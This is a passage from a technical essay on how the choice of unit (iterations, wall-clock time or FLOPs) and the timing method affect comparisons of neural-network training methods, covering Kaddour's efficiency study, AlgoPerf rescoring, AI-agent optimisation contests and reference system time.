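| Lion | 62.0 | 72.0 | 71.4 | 20.8 | 30.7 | 33.7 |
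| Sophia | 73.9 | 71.1 | 72.3 | 26.7 | 31.5 | 34.1 |

Most of the claimed gains disappeared. Layer stacking did best, leading standard training by 4.7 points on T5 after 6 hours, but it trailed by 0.6 points after 24 hours. Its 1.1-point lead on GLUE after 24 hours could be chance, since it is no larger than the standard deviation of the three standard training runs. The methods that use more compute per iteration (selective backprop, RHO loss and Sophia) scored below standard training on GLUE at every budget.

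The experiments used one GPU for at most a day, so the results may not hold for much longer runs. Even so, 24 hours was enough to train T5 to a score only 1.5 points below the published version's.

The result for Lion is less convincing than the others. For BERT, the best learning rate and weight decay were the largest values the group tried, so larger ones might have worked better. Wen and colleagues later found that Lion worked best on their models with a weight decay of about 0.6, six times the highest value in the BERT search.

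### A schedule in iterations and a result in hours

The mismatch between schedule and measurement that Kaddour and colleagues warn about affected the papers that introduced layer stacking, layer dropping, selective backprop and Sophia. Suppose an iteration takes 1 second in standard training and 0.75 seconds with a new method:

- The researchers train both for 36,000 iterations, and the learning rate follows a cosine curve that reaches zero at the last one. Standard training takes 10 hours and the new method takes 7.5.
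- Both runs end with a loss of 2.50. The researchers plot loss against time and see that standard training had a loss of only 2.58 after 7.5 hours. They conclude that the new method is a third faster.
- But after 7.5 hours the standard run had done 27,000 iterations, and its learning rate was still 15% of its peak. At that rate the parameters keep bouncing around a good solution instead of settling into it.
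- A standard run planned for 27,000 iterations would also take 7.5 hours, and its learning rate would be zero by then. If it too reached 2.50, the new method would have no advantage. If it reached 2.53, some of the advantage would be real.

This error comes from setting the budget in one unit and judging the result in another, so researchers who set the budget in FLOPs and judged the result in hours would make it too.

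The same problem can affect comparisons of optimizers that take the same time per iteration. Wen and colleagues found that two optimizers' loss curves can cross several times while the learning rate falls, so the ranking partway through a run may differ from the final ranking.

### Removing the overhead

The mismatch exaggerates a method's advantage, but correcting it doesn't show whether the method would win in a different unit. Kaddour and colleagues tested this more directly by repeating the 12-hour BERT experiment without counting the time spent choosing data, so each method got as many iterations as standard training. In wall-clock time, selective backprop took about 1.7 times as long as standard training, and RHO loss about 5.3 times as long.

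| GLUE score | Equal time | Equal iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 77.8 | 77.8 |
| Selective backprop | 76.6 | 77.9 |
| RHO loss | 76.5 | 77.2 |

Selective backprop is clearly worse than standard training under one unit and about equal under the other, where its lead of 0.1 points is within the noise. At equal iterations, RHO loss reached a slightly lower validation loss than standard training, 2.19 against 2.21, but still did worse on GLUE. The columns are less comparable for RHO loss because it chose from a pool ten times the batch size in the second test and only twice the batch size in the first.

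A FLOP count would have given nearly the same verdict on selective backprop as the clock. With the settings in this test, the method accepts about half the examples it looks at, so each accepted example costs two forward passes for screening. If the program then runs the usual forward and backward passes on the accepted example, the total per parameter and token is

2 × 2 + 6 = 10 FLOPs

compared with 6 in standard training. That is 1.67 times as much, almost exactly the measured increase in time. For RHO loss, ten screening passes raise the total to 26 FLOPs, or 4.3 times as much, so a FLOP count understates the measured factor of 5.3 somewhat.

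The group tested Sophia the same way, without counting the time it spends estimating curvature, and it still trained no faster than AdamW. The paper that introduced Sophia claimed it was twice as fast in iterations, compute and time, so this result at equal iterations is evidence against all three.

Weak baselines may explain these failures if overhead doesn't. Wen and colleagues started from an AdamW training recipe that several optimizer papers, including Sophia's, had used. Changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model. A new optimizer could therefore have seemed twice as fast in any unit only because AdamW was poorly tuned.

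The original result for layer dropping probably came from reduced overfitting rather than from saving compute. The original experiments made 186 passes over a small dataset, while Kaddour's group used fresh text throughout. When the group shrank their dataset so that training made roughly 180 passes over it, the standard model overfitted and layer dropping helped prevent this. The method therefore seems to help when data are scarce.

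### AlgoPerf by time and by iterations

An optimizer that needs more computation per step can also win on wall-clock time. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025) analysed the first AlgoPerf competition, which drew 18 entries from 10 teams. Distributed Shampoo, a matrix-based optimizer and the forerunner of SOAP, won the contest that allowed parallel tuning. Across eight tasks, it took on average 28% less time than the baseline, NAdamW, a well-tuned relative of Adam.

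Shampoo does more arithmetic per update than NAdamW, so at equal batch sizes it must have saved more in iterations than in time. If each iteration took 20% longer, for example, a 28% saving in time would mean 40% fewer iterations. Counting iterations instead of time would probably have widened Shampoo's winning margin.

Shampoo won largely because it reached the target on all but one of the eight tasks. It was the fastest entry on only two, and on translation it took more than twice as long as the fastest. The optimizer CASPR had the third-best average speedup, although it earned credit on only four tasks. That average counts a missed target as reached just as time ran out, which favors methods that often fail.

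For AlgoPerf's 2026 results, Kasimbeg and colleagues rescored 13 entries by number of iterations instead of wall-clock time. Each entry had to use the same settings on nine tasks. Seven entries moved by one place and the rest did not move, so the top four stayed in the same order.

Differences on individual tasks are much larger than those in the overall ranking. The table shows some of the entries that reached the target in language modelling. Entrants could use two software libraries, JAX and PyTorch.

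| Entry | Iterations | Relative time per iteration | Share of time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdEMAMix (PyTorch) | 30,636 | 0.96 | 27% |
| Muon (PyTorch) | 39,220 | 0.90 | 32% |
| NAdamW baseline (JAX) | 47,039 | 1.00 | 43% |
| Schedule-Free AdamW (JAX) | 57,242 | 0.51 | 27% |
| Schedule-Free AdamW v2 (JAX) | 68,640 | 0.52 | 32% |

Schedule-Free AdamW averages past parameters instead of lowering the learning rate. Its first version ties with AdEMAMix in wall-clock time but needs 87% more iterations. The second version needs more iterations than any other entry that reached the target. Entrants choose their own batch sizes, and both versions probably used smaller batches than the baseline, since their iterations took half as long.

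On a task that reconstructs medical scans, the method that finished first by time took the most iterations. The PyTorch version of Schedule-Free AdamW v2 used 27% of the time limit and 12,431 iterations, while the NAdamW baseline used 39% of the limit but only 6,648 iterations. Much of this difference comes from the software and the batch size, so it is weak evidence of which optimizer learns more from each update.

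On other tasks, the choice of unit could hardly affect the ranking. When the task was to predict the properties of molecules, all seven JAX entries took the same time per iteration to within about 5%, so any two with clearly different iteration counts would rank the same by time as by iterations.

### Runs that the clock cut short

The finding that no entry moved more than one place is weaker than it sounds, because the organisers did not rerun any entries. An entry that had not reached a target when its time ran out kept a score of infinity in the new ranking. This happened in 61 of the 117 combinations of 13 entries and nine tasks, so more than half of the scores had to be the same in both rankings.

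This particularly affects entries with slow iterations, because a time limit gives them fewer chances to reach the target. The JAX version of Muon took 1.96 times as long per iteration as the baseline on a task that predicts which advertisements people click, and it missed the target. The baseline needed 9,145 iterations and 61% of the time limit, so a full run at its speed would have lasted about 15,000 iterations. The JAX version of Muon would have been able to do only

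15,000 ÷ 1.96 ≈ 7,650 iterations

The PyTorch version of Muon reached the target after 7,716. The two versions used different settings, so this doesn't prove that the JAX version would have succeeded with a little more time. But the JAX version may have failed only because it ran out of time, and the ranking by iterations still counts it as a failure.

More iterations would not have brought every run to the target. On the molecule task and in translation, the JAX version of Muon had levelled off below the target before the time limit. Kasimbeg and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say they would ideally also have results up to a fixed number of iterations.

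The two versions of Muon also show how much settings can matter. The PyTorch version came sixth and the JAX version tenth. The JAX version is slower because every GPU repeats the matrix calculations for all the layers, while the PyTorch version divides them among the GPUs. When the researchers changed one factor at a time, moving to PyTorch added 0.012 to the JAX version's score of 0.285, and dividing the calculations added another 0.017. Using the PyTorch version's settings then added 0.109, much more than the two code changes combined.

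### Easier targets

Changing the target reordered AlgoPerf's entries far more than changing the unit did. When Kasimbeg and colleagues made every target 10% easier, nine of the 13 entries moved by at least two places, and one rose by ten.

That entry was AdEMAMix, which rose from twelfth to second with the easier targets. It also overtook another version of AdEMAMix, whose slower average of past gradients phased in over 500,000 iterations. No run lasted nearly that long, so this version behaved almost exactly like AdamW. It came second with the original targets, ten places ahead of the working AdEMAMix, but seventh with the easier ones, five places behind it.

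The target affects the results partly through run length, because an entry reaches an easier target sooner. Making all the targets 10% easier shortened runs much more on some tasks than on others. The baseline needed about 5% of its original time to reach the target for click prediction, but about 75% for language modelling.

### AI agents with one unit each

Choosing a unit before designing a method affects which methods people find. Chen and colleagues ran contests in which AI agents rewrote the same language-model training program with different goals, including fewer iterations, less time and fewer FLOPs per token. They tried several systems for organising the agents' work, most of them with both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Each system could run up to 100 experiments per goal, each training for at most ten minutes on an A100.

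| | Iterations | Seconds | Million FLOPs per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | 761 | 600 | 239 |
| Best with Claude Opus 5 | 267 (AutoScientists) | 210 (Sequential Search) | 52 (AutoScientists) |
| Best with GPT-6 Astra | 302 (GEAR) | 240 (GEAR) | 67 (GEAR) |
| Reduction by the best program | 65% | 65% | 78% |

With Claude, the winner depended on the unit. AutoScientists, which coordinates a team of agents, won on iterations and FLOPs, while Sequential Search, which changes one program step by step, won on wall-clock time. With GPT-6 Astra, a system called GEAR won on all three, but the unit changed the ranking below it. Beam Search came second on iterations but tied for last on wall-clock time.

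The difference between the two winners with Claude is too small to mean much. The researchers checked the loss only every 30 seconds, so Sequential Search won on time by a single check, and four of the seven systems tied at 270 seconds. Every experiment also used the same random seed, so we can't tell how much the results would vary with other seeds.

These results also can't show how a single program would rank in different units, because each system searched separately for each goal. When the goal was to save iterations, saving time didn't count, though the rules barred programs from using more FLOPs per token or more memory than the original.

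The larger reduction in FLOPs doesn't mean that FLOPs are easier to save, because this goal counts FLOPs per token and not for the whole run. The original program trained on 399 million tokens in its ten minutes, so it used

399 million × 239 million ≈ 9.5 × 10^16 FLOPs

The winning program needed 4.6 times fewer FLOPs per token, but its run lasted ten minutes, just as the original's did. If it performed as many FLOPs per second as the original, it trained on 4.6 times as many tokens and used the same total compute. Training a smaller model on more data can improve results, as it did for Chinchilla, without reducing training compute.

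### Ten minutes and an hour

Chen and colleagues retrained six of the winning programs for an hour without changing them. All six were well ahead of the original program after 30 minutes but behind it after 60. The savings in the table compare each program at 30 minutes with what the original needed to reach the same quality, in the unit the agents had been minimizing. The last column gives bits per byte, where lower is better.

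| Goal of the search | System | Saving at 30 minutes | Result at 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | AutoScientists | 34.5% | 0.9647 |
| Time | Sequential Search | 28.5% | 0.9662 |
| Tokens | GEAR | 43.3% | 0.9478 |
| Tokens | Sequential Search | 34.4% | 0.9765 |
| Iterations | AutoScientists | 30.1% | 0.9409 |
| Iterations | Sequential Search | 39.6% | 0.9365 |
| Original program | – | – | 0.9295 |

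The programs that agents tuned for iterations came closest to the original, but there are only two of them. All three goals led to programs that did well early and worse later, so the choice of unit doesn't explain the reversal.

The learning-rate schedule probably explains much of it. In the AutoScientists program tuned for time, the learning rate had reached zero after about 24 minutes, so the model could learn almost nothing in the remaining 36. In GEAR's program, it had fallen to 2% of its peak after about 27 minutes. The original program improved from about 0.965 to 0.9295 in its last 14 minutes. A late drop like this is typical of a falling learning rate, which suggests that its schedule lasted the full hour.

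If so, neither comparison is fair. At 30 minutes the new programs had finished their schedules and the original hadn't, which is the error Kaddour's group described. At 60 minutes the new programs had wasted half their time. A fair test would stretch or shorten every schedule to fit the run, and some of the new programs might well keep an advantage. When agents combined earlier discoveries in a new search with hour-long runs, the resulting program beat the original, 0.9112 to 0.9295.

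Rankings can depend on run length even when each run's schedule matches its length. With schedules matched this way, layer stacking on T5 went from far ahead at 6 hours to slightly behind at 24. Wen and colleagues, who measured everything in tokens, report that Muon was the best optimizer in shorter runs. SOAP and Kron, another matrix-based method, overtook it when models trained on 160 tokens per parameter, eight times the usual 20.

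A researcher who tests methods in short runs can at least repeat the comparison at two or three lengths to see whether the gap between the methods grows or shrinks.

### Three runs instead of two

A small addition to the usual experiment would show how much the unit matters for a given method. Most papers train a standard method and a new one for the same number of iterations. A third run could train the standard method for as long as the new one took, with a learning-rate schedule that fits. Using the earlier example of a method with faster iterations:

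| Run | Iterations | Hours | Learning rate reaches zero after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: standard method | 36,000 | 10 | 10 hours |
| B: new method | 36,000 | 7.5 | 7.5 hours |
| C: standard method | 27,000 | 7.5 | 7.5 hours |

Comparing A with B shows which method wins at equal iterations, and comparing B with C shows which wins at equal time. The difference between A and C is the standard method's gain from 9,000 more iterations. If that gain is small compared with B's lead or deficit, both units will favour the same method. Every run completes its schedule.

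The third run matters most when the methods' iteration times are very different. If two optimizers' iteration times differ by only 5%, A and C would be nearly the same run, and the money would be better spent on more random seeds or a longer test. With selective backprop or the JAX version of Muon, iterations can take 1.7 to 2 times as long, so a paper that reports only one unit could mislead readers about which method to use.

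## Making wall-clock times comparable across machines

The main objection to measuring time is that it depends on the machine, the software and chance. Researchers can remove much of this variation, often easily, but differences in code quality are much harder to remove.

### One optimizer in two frameworks

AlgoPerf's latest results include JAX and PyTorch versions of Schedule-Free AdamW v2, timed on the same type of server. The table gives the average time per iteration for seven of the nine tasks, relative to a JAX baseline.

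| Task | JAX | PyTorch | PyTorch ÷ JAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification (ResNet) | 1.17 | 2.81 | 2.4 |
| Image classification (ViT) | 1.10 | 1.87 | 1.7 |
| Molecular properties | 1.03 | 1.14 | 1.1 |
| Translation | 1.05 | 1.12 | 1.1 |
| Click prediction | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| Speech recognition (Conformer) | 1.06 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Speech recognition (DeepSpeech) | 1.04 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

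The two versions used different batch sizes on Conformer, which may explain part of that gap. They used the same batch sizes on the other six tasks, where the ratio still ranges from 0.18 to 2.4. On ResNet, all six PyTorch entries took at least 2.4 times as long as the baseline, while no JAX entry took more than 1.8 times as long, so the optimizer does not explain the slow iterations on that task.

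Kasimbeg and colleagues partly explain the DeepSpeech result by noting that they had turned off a faster JAX routine for the model's recurrent layers because it calculated gradients incorrectly. They are still investigating why the image classifiers run faster in JAX. After the first competition, they had already said that identical running times in the two frameworks were nearly impossible, even for the same calculations.

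The two versions also reached the targets on different sets of tasks. The organisers attribute this to the differences in speed, but speed may not fully explain it. On ViT, the PyTorch version levelled off at about 65% accuracy, below the target of 77%, so extra time would probably not have helped.

Software also affects running time within a single framework. In *Backward-State Policy Is Part of the Learning Algorithm*, a 2026 paper on low-precision training, 20,000-iteration runs of a 390-million-parameter model took 66 to 95 GPU-hours, depending on how the program calculated attention.

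### Dividing Muon's work

The faster PyTorch version divides Muon's matrix calculations among four GPUs. It sorts the matrices by how much arithmetic they need and assigns them to the GPUs in turn, so each GPU does roughly a quarter of the work. The GPUs then exchange the results.

Dividing the work raised Muon's AlgoPerf score from 0.383 to 0.423 with the same settings. A score of 1 would mean the fastest time on every task. The change helped most in translation and click prediction, where large matrices hold most of the parameters. It made little difference in language modelling, because the forward and backward passes take up most of the time there.

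The gain was less than half as large with the settings from the JAX version. Faster code helps most when it brings a run to its target before the time limit, and it can't do that if the settings are too poor for the run to reach the target at all.

### Identical chips with different speeds

Two GPUs of the same model can also differ in speed. Sinha, Guliani and colleagues (2022), in *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal*, tested more than 90% of the GPUs in five large clusters. Performance varied by 8% on average and by up to 22%, even though each cluster used a single GPU model. The slowest outliers took 1.5 times as long as the median GPU. Some of the variation comes from small manufacturing differences, and some from chips slowing down to stay within their power and temperature limits.

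According to *PAL* (2024), which proposes a way to assign jobs to GPUs, slow GPUs stay slow from day to day. When several GPUs have to finish each update together, the update takes as long as the slowest GPU needs. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025) reports that users who asked for four GPUs got a slow one between 22% and 50% of the time, depending on the cluster. If slow GPUs are spread at random, the lower figure implies that about 6% of GPUs are slow. A job on 64 GPUs would then have a 98% chance of including at least one.

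Times also vary on a single machine. Kaddour and colleagues mention hidden background processes, changes in clock rate and operations that don't run the same way every time. Dahl and colleagues suspect that reading data from remote disks added noise to their measurements.

### Identical hardware and repeated runs

The most direct remedy is to time every method on the same type of machine, as AlgoPerf does. This is expensive. The time limits for its nine tasks add up to about 111 hours in the contest without separate tuning runs. With three runs per task on four A100s, one entry could use

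111 hours × 3 × 4 ≈ 1,330 GPU-hours

The actual cost is lower because runs stop when they reach the target, but few laboratories could afford this for every method they want to test. The machine also eventually goes out of date. When AlgoPerf moved from eight V100s to four A100s, the organisers had to recalibrate the time limits.

Repeating a run on the same GPU reduces random variation in the timing, but not the error from that GPU being unusually slow. If times typically deviate by 8% from one GPU to another, averaging over three randomly chosen GPUs reduces the typical error to 4.6%, and reducing it to 1% takes 64 GPUs. Timing both methods on the same GPU takes far fewer GPUs and removes most of this error from the comparison, since a slow GPU slows both methods.

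Researchers also need several random seeds, because luck affects how many iterations a run needs to reach a target. Timing part of each run can be enough. Dahl's group ran most of its baseline algorithms for 20% of the allowed iterations on each of two machines, averaged the times and extrapolated to the full length. The group was not worried about errors below about 1% of the time limit, because the benchmark checked a model's quality only about once per 1% of that limit.

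### Where the timer starts and stops

Researchers can also make times more comparable by stating exactly what they timed. Three recent papers draw the boundaries in different places:

| | Included in the time | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-Research Arena | Updates after the first ten, with all the optimizer's work | Start-up, compilation, evaluation, first ten updates |
| *Measure Neural Mappings* | Data generation, logging, validation during training, recovery checkpoints | Building the model, exporting the final version |
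| *Permute-then-Adapt* | Setup, calibration, training, scheduled validation, saving | Waiting in the queue, separate evaluation |

The first row gives Chen and colleagues' rules for their agent contests. They also make the program wait for the GPU to finish before reading the timer at the start and end of each update. Without this wait, the timer could stop too early, because the CPU launches work on the GPU and moves on before it is done.

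*Measure Neural Mappings* (2026) includes much of the overhead that Chen's group leaves out. *Permute-then-Adapt* (2026), which adapts models that match images with text, counts the whole time a job occupied its GPU. Its jobs ran on three types of GPU, and the paper describes the times as records of cost, not as a controlled comparison of speed. Timing the whole job is the most useful of the three boundaries for someone paying for the GPU, but in short tests comparing optimizers, setup time could obscure the difference between them.

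A measured speedup can depend considerably on which steps are timed. *NewsReX* (2025) compares JAX and PyTorch versions of models that recommend news articles. For one model, a pass through the data took 130 seconds in JAX and 359 in PyTorch, a 2.8× speedup. Over ten passes, with compilation and evaluation included, the speedup was 2.2×. Two other models were only 1.1× faster in JAX in total, mainly because JAX recompiled parts of the program during evaluation.

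Stating what a reported time includes takes almost no effort. Reporting compilation, training and evaluation times separately is better still, because readers can then add up the parts that matter to them.

### Reference system time

Kaddour and colleagues proposed reference system time (RST) for researchers who have to train on whatever machines are free. It works as follows:

- The researchers choose a reference machine and record its hardware and software. For BERT, Kaddour's group used one RTX 3090, a consumer GPU, with specified versions of PyTorch and Nvidia's CUDA software. For T5 they used an A100.
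- They run each method on the reference machine for 1,000 iterations, with the model, batch size and sequence length of the real experiment, and calculate the average time per iteration.
- They train each method on any machine and multiply the number of iterations by the reference time per iteration. The result is the run's RST.
- The learning rate follows RST too, and finishes decaying when the RST budget runs out. The researchers compare the models only at that point.

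For example, suppose two methods each get a budget of 12 hours of RST but must be trained on a slow, shared machine. The machine happens to be busier while the new method trains.

| | Standard method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per iteration on the reference machine | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Iterations in 12 hours of RST | 86,400 | 66,461 |
| Seconds per iteration on the shared machine | 1.20 | 1.95 |
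| Hours on the shared machine | 28.8 | 36.0 |
| RST | 12 hours | 12 hours |

On the shared machine, the new method's iterations appear to take 63% longer than the standard method's, but on the reference machine they take only 30% longer. RST uses the 30% figure, so the busy period doesn't count against the new method. After 16,615 iterations, 9 hours have passed, but the new method has used only 3 hours of RST, and its learning rate is a quarter of the way through its schedule.

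The two timing tests take about 19 minutes on the reference machine, while training both models there would take 24 hours. Researchers can therefore use RST to account for slow and shared machines with very little extra computing time, as long as they can borrow the reference machine briefly.

### Converting updates to hours in 2026

Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026), in *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining Through Model Sharding*, also multiply updates by a measured time per update. They trained groups of small recurrent networks, each on its own GPU, without a backward pass through the network. To estimate a group's training time, they averaged each network's logged time per update, excluding the first 1,000 updates, and used the slowest network's average. Unlike RST, this method measures the time per update in the training runs themselves, so it doesn't correct for a slow machine.

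In their largest experiment, Chaubard and colleagues trained 256 networks for 4.16 million updates each. This comes to about 41,400 GPU-hours at 0.140 seconds per update and about 49,700 at 0.168 seconds. They list both rates as accounting conventions for the same checkpoint, but use the recorded average of 0.142 seconds in their main comparison. The two totals differ by 20%, which is more than many of the speedups that optimizer papers report.

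*Integrating physical principles for universal Hamiltonian learning* (2026) calculates training time on each type of machine by multiplying the median time per update by the number of updates. Training one pair of networks takes 5.3 hours on one H200 or 5.8 hours on two A100s. The median is less sensitive than the mean to occasional long delays, but it can leave out time that is part of a real run. Here, saving checkpoints adds another 2–4% to a complete run.

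### A different reference machine

RST results depend on the strengths and weaknesses of the reference machine. In the example above, suppose the standard method reaches a target after 80,000 iterations and the new one after 64,000. A newer machine might run the standard method twice as fast and handle the new method's extra calculations much better:

| | Standard method | New method |
|---|---|---|
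| Iterations to target | 80,000 | 64,000 |
| Time on the old reference machine | 11.1 hours at 0.50 s | 11.6 hours at 0.65 s |
| Time on the newer machine | 5.6 hours at 0.25 s | 4.9 hours at 0.275 s |

The standard method wins on the old machine but loses on the newer one. Some evidence suggests that changing the GPU can reverse a ranking like this. *DAC-JAX* (2024) compares JAX and PyTorch versions of a program that compresses audio. The JAX version was faster in every test on an RTX 2080, but the PyTorch version was faster for long audio on an L40. The evidence is weak because these tests ran a trained model rather than training one, and the software also differed between the machines.

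For a fixed target, adding another reference machine requires only timing another 1,000 iterations of each method on it. A fixed time budget is harder to convert. On the newer machine, the 12-hour runs in the earlier example would take 6.0 hours with the standard method and 5.1 hours with the new one, so the budgets would no longer be equal. To equalize them, the researchers would have to retrain the new method for about 78,500 iterations, with a longer learning-rate schedule.

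### Iterations that change during a run

A test of 1,000 iterations is long enough to include work that an optimizer does every ten or a hundred updates. It fails when iterations get slower over the course of the run. Suppose layer stacking takes 0.15 seconds per iteration with 4 layers, 0.27 with 8 and 0.50 with 16, and follows the 24-hour schedule that Kaddour's group used:

| Layers | Hours | Iterations |
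|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.0 | 72,000 |
| 8 | 4.2 | 56,000 |
| 16 | 16.8 | 120,960 |

Timing only the first 1,000 iterations would give an estimate of 10.4 hours for the whole run instead of 24. Timing each depth separately fixes this and requires only two more short tests. Layer dropping needs more care because the average number of active layers changes gradually. In reinforcement learning, a language model may write longer answers as it improves, so researchers can't know later iteration times in advance. They would have to save answers from several stages of training and time iterations with answers of similar length on the reference machine.

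### Clusters with different networks

Kaddour and colleagues used a single GPU for each run, though they expect RST to work for distributed training too. Researchers can time 1,000 iterations on a cluster, but the result may be a poor guide to training time on another cluster with a slower network. In the earlier example of eight H100s with batches of 50,000 tokens, a method that avoided exchanging gradients could save at most 8% of the time on the fast network and 42% on the slow one, but it would save nothing on a single GPU.

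The timing test also uses a lot of compute on large clusters. If each iteration takes 5 seconds on 1,024 GPUs, 1,000 iterations use about 1,420 GPU-hours. Such a short test would probably miss the failures and restarts that added days to Beam's training. For large clusters, it is more realistic to report the measured time along with the number of chips, the network speed and the time lost to interruptions.

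### Slow code on a reference machine

RST doesn't correct for poor code, because a slow program is slow on the reference machine too. Measuring this effect requires writing a faster version and running both with the same settings in the same framework, as in Kasimbeg's comparison of Muon with and without divided work. Doing this for every method would take far too much effort, and nobody can be sure that the faster version is the best possible.

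A profiler, which records how long each part of a program takes, can at least put a limit on the possible gain from better code. Suppose the new method's 0.65 seconds per iteration include 0.15 seconds of extra work by the optimizer. Removing all of that work would cut an iteration to 0.50 seconds, and the new method would reach the target on the old reference machine in 8.9 hours instead of 11.6. The standard method takes 11.1 hours, so with better code the new method could take less time than the standard one, but at most 20% less.
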